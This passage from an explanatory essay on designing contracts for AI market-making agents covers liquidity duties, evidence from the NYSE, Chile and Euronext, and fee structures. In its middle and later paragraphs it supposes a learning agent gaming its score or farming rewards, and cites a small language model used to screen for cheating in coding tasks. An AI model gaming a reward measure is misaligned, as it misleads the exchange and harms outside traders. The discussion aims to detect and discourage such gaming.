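Contracts with human market makers offer some evidence on liquidity duties. The most common duty is a maximum spread, according to *Market making obligations and firm value*. The New York Stock Exchange also required its designated market makers to quote at the best price for at least 10% of the day, or 15% in stocks that traded fewer than a million shares a day. Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2017), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, compared stocks on either side of the million-share threshold and found greater depth,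 narrower spreads and more efficient prices where the duties were stricter. But market makers also received a higher rebate in the stocks below the threshold, 0.35 cents a share instead of 0.30, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the duties from that of the rebate.

In Chile, companies received a tax benefit for hiring market makers, and bid-ask spreads narrowed. Van Kervel (2025) attributes about half of the improvement to the market makers' obligations and the rest to other traders, who also began to offer better prices. In the order book example, by contrast, a competitor leaves. The Chilean result is a good reason not to assume that a new market maker will drive others out, though unlike the agent in the example, the Chilean market makers had to meet real obligations.

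People can review what the rules and formulas miss, but they can't read every order from an agent that sends 100,000 a day, so a program could choose which ones they see. Khalifa and colleagues used a small language model to flag cheating in ordinary coding tasks. Its agreement with human reviewers was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so it would be useful for screening but would miss some cases. Manheim also points out that participants may try to please reviewers instead of doing better work.

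It therefore makes sense for most exchanges to block the behaviour that software can recognise exactly, and to use penalties and human review for the rest. Paying the agent a fixed fee, with a modest bonus for low outside costs, would leave it less to gain from gaming the score.

### Would honest market makers leave?

A demanding target may drive away the market makers it is meant to reward. *Minimum obligations of market makers*, a study published by the UK government, explains that if competition has already narrowed the spread until makers earn nothing, a duty to quote an even narrower one makes them lose money. Somebody has to compensate them. *Market Making Contracts, Firm Value, and the IPO Decision* presents a model in which a company can gain by paying them, because investors will pay more for shares they can easily sell.

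A noisy score adds a further cost, because makers don't know what they will earn. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who dislikes risk needs extra pay of

Extra pay = ½ × r × variance of pay

where r measures how much he dislikes risk. If r is 0.001 per dollar and a maker's monthly pay has a standard deviation of $1,000, he needs an extra $500 a month. If the exchange halves the part of his pay that depends on the score, the extra falls to $125. This is another argument for a fixed fee with a small bonus.

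The exchange could also pay the full fee to any maker who keeps outsiders' costs below, say, 3 cents a share, and nothing more for doing better. This weakens the incentive to look for tricks, but makers may then aim for just under 3 cents instead of going lower. Manheim mentions a similar case, in which airlines schedule their crews as close as possible to the legal limit on working hours.

Manheim warns that participants respond less to a measure if they can't see how to improve it. A learning agent doesn't have this problem, since it only needs to find out which actions earn rewards. A complicated formula could therefore discourage small, honest firms while sophisticated reward farmers stay. It would be safer to publish a simple target and have the exchange run the complicated checks.

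The contract studies give some idea of what makers respond to, though they don't test complexity. *Market Liquidity and Competition Among Designated Market Makers* (Bellia, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2024) studied changes to contracts on Euronext Paris. Quoted and effective spreads fell, and liquidity improved most in the stocks where competition between market makers increased most. A 2020 draft by Bellia, Pelizzon and colleagues, *Designated Market Makers*, reported that small changes in rebates and requirements had no tangible effect. If that is right, an exchange can tighten its rules slightly without losing many makers, but it is unlikely to gain much from a slightly better formula.

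An exchange can test the objection by introducing the new target in a randomly chosen half of its markets, then counting how many makers leave and comparing what outsiders pay in the two halves. If makers leave but outsiders pay no more, the exchange has probably lost only quotes that nobody was using.
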